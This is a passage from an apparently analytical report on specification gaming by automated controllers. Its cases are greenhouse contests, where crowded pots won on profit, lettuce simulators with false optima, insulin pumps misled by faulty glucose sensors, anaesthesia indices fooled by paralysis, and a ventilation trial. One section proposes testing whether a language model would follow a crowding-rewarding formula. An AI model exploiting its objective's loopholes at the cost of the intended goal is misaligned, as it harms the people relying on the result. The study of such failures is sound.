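### How the formula rewards crowding

With the terms rearranged, the profit formula is:

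net profit per m² per day = (gains per pot − running costs per pot) × average pots per m² ÷ days until harvest

Gains are the price of a potted plant minus €0.75 for the young plant, pot and soil. Running costs cover heat, electricity, carbon dioxide and equipment. The formula as printed leaves out the division by days, but the published results include it. Most running costs depend on the floor area, so each pot's share falls when the pots are placed closer together.

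Suppose each pot brings in €1.00 and running the greenhouse costs €15 per square metre over a 75-day crop. These are invented round numbers.

| | 20 pots per m² | 40 pots per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gains per pot | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Running costs per pot | €0.75 | €0.375 |
| Profit per pot | €0.25 | €0.625 |
| Profit per m² | €5 | €25 |
| Profit per m² per day | €0.07 | €0.33 |

Doubling the number of pots from 20 to 40 multiplies the profit by five, because income doubles while the cost of the greenhouse stays the same. Crowding could therefore be more profitable even if buyers offered less for the uglier plants it produced. At 50 cents less per plant, the 40 pots would bring in €20 and leave the same €5 profit as the 20 well-spaced ones. Under the contest's rules, buyers never offered less for an ugly plant.

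### The winning crop

IDEAS, a team of six researchers from Zhejiang University in China, averaged 39.7 pots per square metre. It earned €0.34 per square metre per day, almost twice as much as MuGrow, which came second on profit with €0.18. WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) attributes the win to IDEAS's pot density, which it describes as almost twice that of most other teams. But in the published averages, the density was 1.2 to 1.7 times that of the other teams.

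Density is enough to explain IDEAS's lead over the organisers' reference algorithm. IDEAS's running costs came to about €17.50 per square metre. With the same costs and prices but the reference's 25.3 pots, it would have earned €0.13 per day, the same as the reference. Density accounts for a little over half of IDEAS's lead over MuGrow, and much of the rest comes from MuGrow's heavy use of lamps.

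IDEAS left its plants close together until 20 October, nearly seven weeks after planting. By then they had stretched towards the light and grown into one another, and the greenhouse staff found it difficult to separate them. The plants had slightly fewer fruits than those in other compartments, and more fruits under 6 grams. Near harvest, heavy fruit pulled over many plants in the other compartments, but IDEAS's plants stayed upright because they were leaning on each other. A customer who bought a single plant would not get that support.

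In several compartments the lower leaves turned yellow, and stretching made stems thin and plants unstable and hard to move. The organisers note that these effects mattered little in the experiment because the objective did not include them, but that a commercial grower might have to consider them. HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* also reports that the crop "no longer looked attractive, but that was not the goal".

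This is an omitted cost under the earlier classification, but the evidence is mostly staff observations. The published results don't rate the plants' appearance or count yellow leaves by compartment, and each strategy was tested in only one compartment for one season. Yellowing and toppling also happened in less crowded crops. The stretching and tangling are easier to attribute to density, since plants that shade one another are known to stretch.

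Based on the contest's figures, the two teams would have tied if buyers had paid full price for MuGrow's pots and about 30 cents less, a sixth of the basic price, for each of IDEAS's. That does not seem a large discount for a tangled, unstable pot plant, but the contest did not test what buyers would pay.

### Did the winner expose a needless custom?

Stef Maree, a data scientist at WUR and one of the organisers, sees the result more favourably. Growers space out their pots so that all the leaves get light and the plants keep a good shape. In WUR's account of the result, Maree says that a good yield turned out not to need this spacing, and that growers may have more room to depart from their usual standards. On this reading, the winner ignored a habit that costs money and brings no benefit, which is what people hope an optimiser will do.

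The harvest partly supports him. IDEAS produced 10.7 grams of fruit per mole of light (a count of the photons plants can use), compared with 7.0 to 8.4 in the other compartments and 7.7 in earlier research. Over a full year, its harvest would be 45 kilograms per square metre, while commercial growers of cherry tomatoes on tall, wire-supported plants get about 30 in greenhouses with lamps.

But most of that difference comes from the dwarf tomato system as a whole. MuGrow's harvest is equivalent to 44 kilograms a year with only 33 pots per square metre, although it used far more light. The reference reached 35 kilograms with 25 pots. All these annual figures are extrapolated from one autumn crop of 70 to 80 days, on the assumption that the next crop starts at once and does equally well.

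The fruit is also expensive to grow, despite the high yield. Dividing each team's costs, including the young plants, by its ripe fruit gives €5.43 per kilogram for IDEAS and €5.16 for the more widely spaced reference. The young plants alone cost IDEAS €3.42 per kilogram of fruit. In the 2020 contest, cherry tomatoes earned roughly €2.60 per kilogram. Cheaper young plants or higher tomato prices could change this, but on these figures the crop makes money only if people buy the whole plant, and they would care how it looks.

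Maree is therefore right about yield, but yield did not make the pots worth €1.80. A stretched stem is a defect only when the customer buys the whole plant rather than a punnet of tomatoes. The price rule mixed the two markets. It priced pots by their ripe fruit, as a fruit seller would, but added nothing for fruit above 150 grams, which makes sense only for someone selling whole plants.

Whether this was specification gaming depends on what the organisers wanted. They knew that their formula left out ornamental value. Afterwards, they presented the high density as a promising finding and mentioned the side effects as something for commercial growers to consider. That fits the view that owners decide which side effects to accept, at least for a contest in which nobody's income depended on selling the plants. A nursery that used the same formula to grow pot plants for shops would probably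 not want the trade-off. There, the same density would count as gaming if maximising profit had led to it.

### Harvesting too late for their own profit

A controller that fully exploited the 2024 formula would also have harvested at the most profitable time, but none did. The organisers estimate that every compartment could have been more profitable if harvested 5 to 11 days earlier. IDEAS would have gained €0.06 per square metre per day, or 17%, and MuGrow €0.09, or 50%. To make these estimates, the organisers drew straight lines between a few measurements, most of them on only six plants, and assumed that the fruit's dry matter would have been the same. The exact dates are therefore uncertain, but all six compartments were harvested too late by this estimate.

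It was sensible to wait a little, because a crop with too little red fruit earned nothing, while one harvested a few days late lost only part of its profit. But at harvest at least 76% of the fruit was red in every compartment, far above the required third. The organisers think the main problem was probably that ripeness was hard to judge. The camera was above the plants, so leaves hid the lower fruit, and dense planting made this worse. Two of the teams would have harvested even later if people had not stepped in.

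In the deciding lettuce crop of 2022, all five teams also harvested late, between five and nine days after the heads had reached the target weight. The reference was one day late. Petropoulou and colleagues could not calculate the lost profit because they did not know how many heads would have been saleable earlier.

These mistakes are good evidence for the control-fault view. The teams had good reason to harvest on time but failed because their algorithms could not measure the crop well enough. The mistakes also make the contests a weaker test of the first view, which is about strong optimisers. An algorithm that misses a 50% gain from harvesting earlier has not searched very thoroughly for ways to raise its score, so the small number of exploits in these contests is weak evidence of what a better algorithm would find.

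Better optimisation would not necessarily have made the product worse. WUR wanted plants with some fruit still to ripen, but 98% of Tomatonuts' fruit was red by the time the team harvested. Harvesting at the most profitable time would have left more fruit for the buyer to watch ripen. Maximising profit would therefore have served the product's purpose on harvest date, although it worked against that purpose on spacing.

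### Who chose the density?

It is unclear whether an algorithm discovered the advantage of crowding. The 2024 rules kept the teams' code confidential, and WUR promised to delete it after the contest. The teams could publish their methods, but the organisers analysed only the choices that the algorithms sent to the greenhouse.

People appear to have made some of these choices. AgriFusion's captain told HortiDaily that the team limited itself to 25 pots per square metre because it feared pests, and would have used more if it had known how well the pest control would work. MuGrow's members restricted their lighting algorithm because they did not fully trust it, and it then used more light than the crop needed. In 2018, too, most teams left pruning to rules written by experts, and Sonoma's winning strategy relied on a hand-written expert policy.

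An optimiser could also have found the advantage of crowding by trying different densities in the qualifying round, where teams had to choose plant density over time in a simulator to maximise net profit. But no search is needed, because anyone who works through the formula with two densities, as in the table above, will notice that more pots mean more profit.

If a person at IDEAS chose the density, the contest is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a team of people, much like the rat bounty in Hanoi, and is poor evidence that optimising software finds loopholes its designers have missed. The effect on the plants is the same whoever chose the density, and putting a price on their appearance would discourage crowding in either case. Restricting what the algorithm may try would help only if the algorithm chose the density.

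### The 2026 edition and language models

The competition's page, WUR's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, announces a fifth edition for 2026 but doesn't name the crop or the scoring rule. If plants' prices depended on their appearance, the new edition would be a useful comparison with 2024, especially if the crop were again a pot plant. If crowding disappeared once it was no longer profitable, the 2024 damage would look even more like a result of the organisers' price rule. If the winning plants instead looked good from the camera's angle but were poor underneath, that would be much better evidence of gaming.

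The greenhouse sector also uses general-purpose language models as office tools. Nieuwe Oogst's *Teler, adviseur en AI werken samen aan teeltresultaat* (2026) reports that at a digitalisation event in Bleiswijk in September 2026, at least 95% of those present said they used AI, and at least half had a paid subscription, mostly to Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. A subscription does not mean that a model runs the greenhouse. If the model only gives advice, a grower still decides what to do and can see if the plants are falling over.

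A language model in control of a crop could behave differently from the contest algorithms, because it was trained on text about people buying pot plants for their looks. It might space the pots out even if the formula rewards crowding, or it might follow the formula anyway. An experimenter could test this with the 2024 contest by giving a model the price rule and WUR's description of the product, then measuring how far apart it places the plants.

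## Do loopholes found in greenhouse simulators exist in real plants?

Real crops grow slowly, so much of the research on greenhouse controllers uses simulators, where an optimiser gets thousands of chances to find a strategy that works only on simulated plants. In the clearest example, simulated lettuce grew very well and earned high profits in air that would endanger a real crop. That study didn't include real plants, but Wageningen researchers have tested a simulator-trained controller on real cucumbers. The plants stayed healthy, though they seem to have used light less efficiently than the simulated crop.

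### How a model grows a lettuce

Much of the work on lettuce uses a model that Eldert van Henten developed in Wageningen in 1994. It reduces the crop to one number, its dry weight per square metre, and describes the air by its carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. At each moment:

growth = 0.544 × photosynthesis − respiration

photosynthesis = leaf cover × (L × C) ÷ (L + C)

L is the rate of photosynthesis that the sunlight could support, and C is the rate that the carbon dioxide could support. The formula keeps the result below the smaller of the two, so extra carbon dioxide helps little in dim light. C also depends on temperature, peaking at about 22.5 °C and falling to zero near 3 °C and 42 °C. Leaf cover is the share of the light that the leaves catch. Respiration is the sugar the plant burns to stay alive. It increases with the plant's weight and doubles with every 10 °C of warming.

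Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control*, list the model's constants. At 15 °C, with sunlight of 200 watts per square metre and full leaf cover, they give:

| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | L | C | Photosynthesis at 70% humidity | Photosynthesis at 95% humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
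| 1,600 | 0.71 | 4.89 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3,200 | 0.71 | 9.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the simulator, more carbon dioxide always increases growth, though by smaller and smaller amounts, and no concentration harms the plant. Humidity has no effect on growth.

Both simplifications are reasonable in an ordinary greenhouse. Sun, Coules and colleagues explain in *A lettuce growth model responding to a broad range of greenhouse climates* that researchers developed the existing lettuce models mainly for typical conditions, and that van Henten's covers only air temperatures from 5 to 40 °C. Van Henten kept humidity between two limits and assumed that it did not affect the crop within them. The model is therefore valid only within these limits, because outside them the equations still produce a number but no measurements support it.

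### Forty days of simulated lettuce

Mallick and colleagues simulated crops grown for 40 days, a standard growing time for lettuce. A controller set carbon dioxide injection, ventilation and heating every 15 minutes. It was supposed to keep carbon dioxide at or below 1,600 parts per million and relative humidity at or below 70%. The temperature had to stay between 15 and 20 °C in daylight and between 10 and 15 °C in the dark.

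The study scored each controller on the final dry weight of the lettuce, on profit, and on how far and how often the air went outside the limits. Profit was a fixed sum plus a payment for the lettuce's weight, minus the cost of heat and carbon dioxide, with no charge for ventilation.

Real controllers never have a perfect model, so Mallick and colleagues assumed that the true values of the 28 constants were unknown, except that each lay within a range of 20% either way. They then compared these controllers over 100 growing cycles, using random variations on one 40-day weather record:

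| Controller | How it chose its actions | Broken limits | Yield and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal MPC | Planned six hours ahead with the correct constants | Very few | The standard for comparison |
| Ordinary MPC | Planned with wrong constants | Very many | Both very high |
| Robust MPC, 5 samples | Planned for five possible sets of constants at once | Very many | Both very high |
| Robust MPC, more samples | Planned for 10 or 20 sets at once | Fewer, but still too many | Both much lower |
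| Deep RL | Learned by trial and error, without a planning model | Fewer than robust MPC | Yield above the ideal controller's, profit below it |
| Learned MPC | Started with wrong constants and adjusted them after each crop | Close to the ideal controller | Profit above deep RL's |

The controller that did best on yield and profit was among those that broke the limits most. Mallick and colleagues attribute its results to unrealistic growth in the model when carbon dioxide and humidity are dangerously high. Since humidity doesn't appear in the growth equation, its effect must be indirect. Opening the vents dries the air, but it also lets out heat and carbon dioxide that the grower has paid for. A controller that ventilates too little keeps both, and the simulated lettuce never catches the diseases that damp air encourages.

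The deep RL controller made less profit because it used the equipment inefficiently, so the extra heat and carbon dioxide cost more than the extra lettuce was worth. Its reward also differed slightly from profit, adding points for each gram of growth and subtracting points for using the equipment and for breaking limits. But the learned MPC trained on the same reward and did better on both reward and profit, so the deep RL controller's low profit came at least partly from poor optimisation.

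During its first training crop, the learned MPC designed by Mallick and colleagues let humidity stay above the limit almost the whole time and let carbon dioxide exceed its limit several times near the end. After 100 training crops, carbon dioxide stayed within its limit and humidity went over only briefly. The controller also lost less yield than the more cautious robust versions. It needed about 0.04 seconds per decision, compared with 1.2 seconds for robust MPC with 20 samples.

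This shows that a controller can learn to cope with wrong constants. The test didn't cover biology missing from the planning model, because the simulated greenhouse used the same equations. If real lettuce suffered at 65% humidity, none of these controllers could have learned that.

### Did the controllers look for the loophole?

The controllers that broke the limits may have scored highly because the optimiser found a false optimum, a climate that is excellent for simulated lettuce but bad for real lettuce. That would be specification gaming. Alternatively, a wrong model may have led the controller to that climate by accident and the simulator happened to reward the mistake, which would not be specification gaming.

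The second explanation fits the ordinary MPC much better. The ideal controller, which planned over the same horizon but had the correct constants, broke very few limits. The ordinary MPC was designed to stay within the limits but broke many because it mispredicted the greenhouse air, and its unrealistic profit was a side effect. Training also made the learned MPC's climate safer, which is the opposite of what the gaming explanation predicts, though its reward included a heavy penalty for broken limits.

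Optimisation may still have contributed. Ventilation wastes heat and carbon dioxide, so the most profitable permitted climate is probably close to the humidity limit, where a small forecasting error can push humidity over the limit. A company that tried twenty controllers in this simulator and kept the most profitable could also inadvertently select for unrealistic growth, even if no single controller had optimised for it.

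There is better evidence that a false optimum exists than that controllers find it. An earlier comparison on the same lettuce model, Morcego, Yin and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Versus Model Predictive Control on Greenhouse Climate Control* (2023), also found that deep RL grew more lettuce than MPC but earned less. Over 40 days, deep RL made 2.195 guilders (the old Dutch currency, which these studies still use) per square metre, against 2.504 for MPC. It also controlled humidity less strictly, which Morcego and colleagues say could harm the crop's health.

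Morcego and colleagues chose not to simply reward the RL controller for profit, because they expected an RL agent to take a shortcut that would endanger the crop. Running the fans at maximum with no heating or added carbon dioxide produced a profit of 1.894 guilders, more than either MPC (1.843) or RL (1.788) in what appears to be the same three-day test, but it made the temperature and humidity very dangerous for the lettuce. They don't report training an RL agent that took this shortcut.

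The shortcut's success depends heavily on the profit formula, which starts at 1.8 guilders per square metre before counting any lettuce. A strategy that spends nothing therefore begins with 95% of its final score of 1.894 guilders. The three-day test is also too short for slow growth to reduce profit much. Both controllers earned more than 1.894 guilders over a full crop, so a longer test might remove the shortcut's advantage without any change to the simulated plant.

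Sun and colleagues describe a loophole in the model's biology. In the dark, plants respire but don't photosynthesize, and by van Henten's equation a plant burns half as much sugar on a 5 °C night as on a 15 °C night. Simulated lettuce therefore benefits from very cold nights, which slow the growth of real lettuce. Sun and colleagues warn that an optimal controller with no temperature limits might cool the greenhouse too much. They predict this from the equations and did not run such a controller.

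Developers have several ways to make a controller less dependent on one simulator, but none of them reliably exposes this kind of error. *GreenLight-Gym* (2024) varies 28 crop constants by up to 30% during training. This prepares a controller for plants that grow a little faster or slower, but changing constants can't add an effect that the equations leave out. Van Laatum and colleagues tested their tomato controller on weather that was not in its training data. This is a good check on how the controller handles weather, but not on the simulated plant. *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021) ran its tests in a separate simulator built by experts, because real experiments take a long time. That can catch a loophole in the training simulator, unless both simulators leave out the same harm.

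### From simulation to real crops

Competition teams have often found the move to a real greenhouse difficult. HortiDaily reports that Tomatonuts, which came fifth in 2024, acknowledged a significant difference between simulations and real greenhouse conditions. Another team, Trigger, found that it knew too little about the greenhouse's technical systems. These are ordinary engineering problems, and neither account mentions a strategy that exploited the simulator.

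The 2022 lettuce contest gives a more encouraging result, because skill in the simulator carried over to real plants at least once. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), whose team came second of 46 in the simulator round, describe that round in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*. The winning team, Koala, made a simulated profit of 8.68 and later made the highest profit with real lettuce (€5.93 per square metre). The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the simulator's error, because the weather differed and Koala had time to change its algorithm.

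The rules allowed Liu, Choi and Liu only 200 runs of the final simulator, so they trained a neural network to imitate the simulators. Its predictions became less accurate as the forecast lengthened from one step to twenty, because each step built on the errors of the previous one. A controller trained on such a network can exploit the network's mistakes as well as the original simulator's.

The most useful trial for this question is AGROS, the Wageningen cucumber project. In *AGROS*, Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues compared three methods of control from January to May 2023, each in one 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment. Experienced growers managed the first compartment. The second used a digital twin, a simulation of the greenhouse and crop that researchers kept up to date with measurements. An RL controller trained entirely in simulation ran the third.

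The RL controller copied the growers' settings for the first three weeks. It then took over the lamps, heating, screens and carbon dioxide, while irrigation and fruit pruning stayed outside its control. It received weather and indoor climate data but no information about the plants, which Dieleman and colleagues call a major limitation. The crop was healthy and productive, and the main results were:

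| Control | Cucumbers per mole of light | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Growers | 24.5 g | Highest |
| RL | 22.2 g | Second |
| Digital twin | 20.1 g | Lowest |

In *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, a talk on the same trial, Dieleman, Elings and colleagues report that the RL controller trained on a simulated crop that used light very efficiently, so it chose many hours of lighting, much as the growers did. The growers expected about 25 grams of cucumbers per mole of light. At that rate, a mole of lamplight brings in 4.3 cents, which almost covers its cost of 4.4 cents at peak electricity prices. At the 22.2 grams the RL crop achieved, a mole brings in only about 3.8 cents, which is less than the peak cost but more than the off-peak cost of 3.3 cents.

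This is the closest thing to a measured simulator error on a real crop. The error made electricity a worse investment than the controller's training had suggested, but it didn't visibly harm the plants. The published results omit the profit the simulator predicted for this crop, so readers can't calculate how much of the expected gain was lost.

Daily temperatures and light varied much more in both of the trial's automated compartments than in the growers' compartment, and the talk suggests that this may be why the plants in the automated compartments used light less efficiently. If so, the simulator understated the harm from unsteady temperatures, and an optimiser could exploit that error. The final report, however, says that the RL crop coped well with the swings. Differences in the number of fruits left on the plants could also explain the lower efficiency, and the trial cannot separate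 these causes because it had only one compartment per method.

Even so, the trial is evidence against a strong version of the gaming view. The controller went through more than two million simulations, according to WUR's *Profitable cultivation possible with AI*, and still learned a strategy that grew good cucumbers. Researcher Guido Jansen says there that the controller made some strange choices early in training, and that such systems can only deal with situations they know.

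An earlier project in China had a better commercial result. In *iGrow*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to simulate tomato crops and then searched it for profitable strategies. In this simulator, their best algorithm earned 286% more than the strategy of Automatoes, the team that won the 2020 contest. In real greenhouses in Liaoning province, the system earned 93% more than local growers, in a comparison of seven greenhouses with two. The yield was 10% higher and the fruit sold for about 11% more per kilogram, and neither figure suggests damage to the crop.

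The 286% and 93% figures have different baselines, so the fall between them doesn't measure simulator error. Cao and colleagues' method also updates the simulator with new measurements while the crop grows and recalculates the strategy, so a false optimum might not have lasted long. They checked the simulator's profit forecast against Automatoes' real crop and found that including five real crops in the training data made the forecast more accurate. But people had helped choose Automatoes' strategy. The strategy an optimiser rates highest may be very different from anything growers have tried, and a simulator is most likely to be wrong about such strategies.

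Newer trials have added little on this point. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) tested controllers in a miniature greenhouse with a live plant, but the controllers regulated only temperature, so harm to the plant would not have changed their score. WUR ran a second cucumber trial from January to May 2026, again with a simulation-trained AI controlling one greenhouse. *AGROS II* reports that the digital twin controlled climate and water effectively and that the growers' greenhouse produced as planned, but it gives no result for the AI. In the trial planned for 2027, growers will stay in control, with support from a digital twin.

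### A test with real lettuce

Lettuce would suit a decisive experiment because each crop takes only 40 days. Researchers could train one controller to maximise profit within the usual climate limits and another without them, and record the yield and profit that the simulator predicts for each. They would then grow several real crops under each controller and others under human growers for comparison, weigh the heads, and count diseased or damaged plants. If the unrestricted controller made more profit than the restricted one in the simulator but less in the greenhouse, its simulated advantage would have come from exploiting the simulator.

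The researchers could also test whether optimisation was responsible by growing crops under versions of the same controller saved early, midway and late in training. If the simulator just had a general bias in its predictions for lettuce, it would overestimate the profit from all three versions by a similar amount. If the controller were learning to exploit loopholes, the overestimate would grow from one version to the next.

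A cheaper first step would be to run controllers trained on van Henten's model inside the newer model by Sun and colleagues, which includes humidity and extreme temperatures. Sun's *Raw data and source code* (2024) describes fitting the newer model to a cold-season crop and testing it on two others, one from a warm season and one from a mixed season. The model's typical errors in dry weight were 10.5 to 24.9%, so it could expose large false gains but not small ones. It also leaves out disease, one of the main dangers of damp air, so a controller that did well in it could still ruin a real crop.

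## Does a good reading mean a healthy patient?

A controller used on real patients still has only sensor readings to go on, and a patient with good readings can be unwell for two reasons. The reading may be false, as when a sensor shows a glucose of 110 mg/dL but the patient's blood glucose is 250. Or the reading may be accurate but matter less than assumed, so that keeping it on target doesn't improve the patient's health or survival. A better sensor solves only the first problem. To find out whether an accurate reading matters, researchers have to change the measured value in some patients but not others and compare how the two groups fare.

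### False lows and false highs

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the wearer's real glucose. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line were in the United States, roughly half of them already used or expired. At that point the company had counted 736 severe events and seven deaths worldwide associated with the fault, with 57 of the events and none of the deaths in the United States. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* puts the recall in the agency's most serious class. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

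The July 2024 recall for falsely high readings was smaller. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers three lots of Libre 3 sensors, a small number of which were faulty. It records two injuries and no deaths. Far fewer sensors had this fault, so these counts don't show that false highs are the safer error.

Neither notice describes a pump giving a wrong dose. FDA says false lows are dangerous because people who believe them may, for example, eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. It also doesn't count how many of the injured wore a pump that took its readings from the sensor. The reports therefore provide evidence about the sensors but don't show that any pump was at fault. But some automated systems do use Libre 3 sensors, and simple arithmetic shows what a pump would do with the same false readings.

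Suppose a controller aims for 120 mg/dL and stops insulin when the reading falls to 70. Its sensor is wrong by the same amount all the time, and the controller otherwise works perfectly:

| Sensor error (mg/dL) | Reading the controller achieves | Real glucose | Real glucose when insulin stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 too low | 120 | 180 | 130 |
| None | 120 | 120 | 70 |
| 60 too high | 120 | 60 | 10 |

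In all three cases the wearer's app shows ideal control. When the sensor reads low, the wearer's glucose stays at the top of the usual target range, which does damage only slowly. When it reads high, the controller keeps the wearer in a permanent low, and the rule that stops insulin doesn't help because the wearer would be unconscious long before the reading fell to 70. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* identifies the same two dangers. It also cites a study of a system that gave both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The glucagon prevented lows less effectively when false high readings delayed it.

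A large false low is dangerous too. The invented patient from the insulin section receives about 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 42.5 mg/dL. If the sensor shows 65 mg/dL for four hours while the real figure is 200, the pump withholds about 3.3 units. The patient's glucose eventually rises to about 340 mg/dL, roughly 140 higher than it would have been. Eating 15 grams of sugar in response to the alarm would add another 64 mg/dL. Neither the pump nor the patient corrects the other's mistake, because both are responding to the same false reading.

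Losing the sensor signal triggers a fallback to preprogrammed insulin rates, but a false reading doesn't, because it still arrives on time. The trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* therefore has participants compare the sensor with a finger-stick test before breakfast and the evening meal, and recalibrate it if it reads more than 3 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) too high. It sets no such limit for readings that are too low, presumably because a falsely high reading can lead to too much insulin, which is the more urgent danger.

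### A child asleep on the sensor

A sensor with no manufacturing fault can also give falsely low readings when the wearer lies on it. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* explains that the pressure squeezes the small blood vessels around the sensor, so less glucose reaches the fluid it measures. *Susceptibility of interstitial continuous glucose monitor performance to sleeping position* (2013) was an early attempt to study this systematically, after years of anecdotes. According to *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them*, individual sensors in that study sometimes strayed more than 25 mg/dL from the median, and these errors were directly related to people lying on the sensors.

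An error of that size can stop a pump, since a real glucose of 95 would read as 70. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes a ten-year-old boy who wore a Libre 3 sensor and a pump running the CamAPS FX algorithm. When he lay on the sensor, the reading dropped and the system reduced or suspended his insulin. After the pressure came off, his glucose often rose well above target. Restoring the background insulin did not always bring it down, so his carers gave 18 manual correction doses in two weeks. Because the algorithm had also resumed delivery by then, these doses raised the risk of a real low, and the carers stayed up for another 90 to 120 minutes each time to watch for one. They had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights.

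The data cover one child over two weeks, and Altnickel presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The recorded extremes, 39 and 419 mg/dL, come from a sensor whose accuracy is in doubt, and the count of 14 lows doesn't separate real ones from false ones. Altnickel writes that the boy's glucose control had improved on the system, but had no comparable record from before the boy started using it.

The sequence still illustrates how a false reading can cause real harm, since the sensor's false low led to an actual high in the child's blood. The cause was a sensor fault rather than gaming, because the algorithm did not affect how the boy slept and did not benefit from the error.

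### An awake patient with an anaesthetised reading

Anaesthetists often use a monitor that turns electrical activity at the forehead into a single number. The best known is the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists usually aim for a value between 40 and 60 during surgery, and anything under 40 counts as too deep. Most automated anaesthesia systems use such an index, much as an insulin controller uses glucose readings.

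Electrodes on the forehead pick up muscle activity as well as brain activity. Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them but does not make them unconscious. A paralysed patient cannot move or speak to show that they are awake, so the index is most needed when the muscle signal is missing.

In *The bispectral index declines during neuromuscular block in fully awake persons* (2003), Messner, Beese and colleagues used muscle relaxants to paralyse three volunteers who had received no anaesthetic. The volunteers were the researchers themselves, according to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a post on an anaesthesia blog. Their lowest readings ranged from 9 to 64. A reading of 9 would normally mean that the brain had almost no electrical activity.

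Twelve years later, Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten anaesthesia professionals and newer monitors. An inflated cuff kept the relaxant out of one arm so the volunteers could signal that they were awake. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the index fell to a median of 66 with one relaxant, succinylcholine, and 73 with another, rocuronium. Some volunteers had readings in the 40s, and some had readings that stayed below 60 for several minutes. Their brain-wave recordings had not changed, except that the signals from muscle and eye movements were gone.

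Schuller's group later played the recordings from these volunteers into two other makes of monitor. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2023), one of the monitor's two indices fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The monitor also gave different results when the researchers replayed the same recording. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025), the monitor's index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of its values during paralysis were under 60. The fault therefore affects monitors from more than one manufacturer. But the later results come from the same ten people, so they add evidence about monitors but not about how patients vary.

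A closed loop with a target range of 40 to 60 would give more anaesthetic to a volunteer with a reading of 66 or 73, which is what an awake patient needs, but not to one with a reading of 45. The controller in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020) had a minimum dose for each drug, so it could not stop the anaesthetic altogether. But the minimum for propofol, the drug that keeps the patient unconscious, was 0.5 micrograms per millilitre, far below the usual level for surgery.

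Joosten and colleagues gave rocuronium, which paralyses muscles, throughout each operation. Their controller also received the monitor's measures of muscle activity and signal quality. Those inputs can show when muscle tension is raising the index, but they are less useful in a paralysed patient, whose muscles are quiet whether or not the patient is awake. An anaesthetist was present and could override the system.

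None of this shows that closed loops leave patients awake. Surgical patients receive anaesthetic before the relaxant takes effect, so the anaesthetic is usually the cause of a low index. The volunteer studies show that the index alone is not enough to tell whether the anaesthetic or the relaxant lowered it, but they do not measure how often the relaxant's effect is mistaken for the anaesthetic's in an operating theatre.

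### Better ventilation, the same survival

Finding out whether accurate readings matter for patients' health takes randomised trials that record both how well the controller kept to its target and what happened to the patients. The newest large one is ACTiVE, which tested automated breathing support in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units and was published as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026).

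The system, INTELLiVENT-ASV, measures the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and the oxygen saturation of the blood. It uses these to set how much air the patient gets per minute, how much oxygen the air contains, and how much pressure stays in the lungs between breaths. Many combinations of breath size and breathing rate deliver the same amount of air, and the system uses formulas to find the one that takes the least work. Doctors set different targets for different conditions. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial on an intensive care website, lists an oxygen target of 95 to 99% for patients with brain injuries and 92 to 96% for patients with ordinary lungs.

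The trial's main measure was the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient was alive and breathing without the machine. Patients who died scored zero. The results for 1,201 patients were:

| Measure | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Time-graded ventilation in the critical zone | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| Severe shortage of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, such as turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |
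| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The automated group had better ventilation but did not live longer or leave the ventilator sooner. The differences in low oxygen and rescue treatment were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

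The evidence that ventilation improved is also weaker than it looks. Researchers had enough data to grade ventilation in only 13% of patients, and The Bottom Line notes that the grading criteria were subjective. The trial was designed to detect a difference of a day and a half in time off the ventilator, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

One likely reason for the result is that the comparison group got unusually careful treatment. Its doctors followed a strict lung-protection protocol and checked at least three times a day whether the patient could manage with less support. Another likely reason is that the outcome often depended on something other than the ventilator. More than half the patients were on it because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and finer control of their breathing may do little for an injured brain. Automation might show more benefit in hospitals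 with fewer specialists, but ACTiVE did not test this.

### Anaesthesia closer to its target

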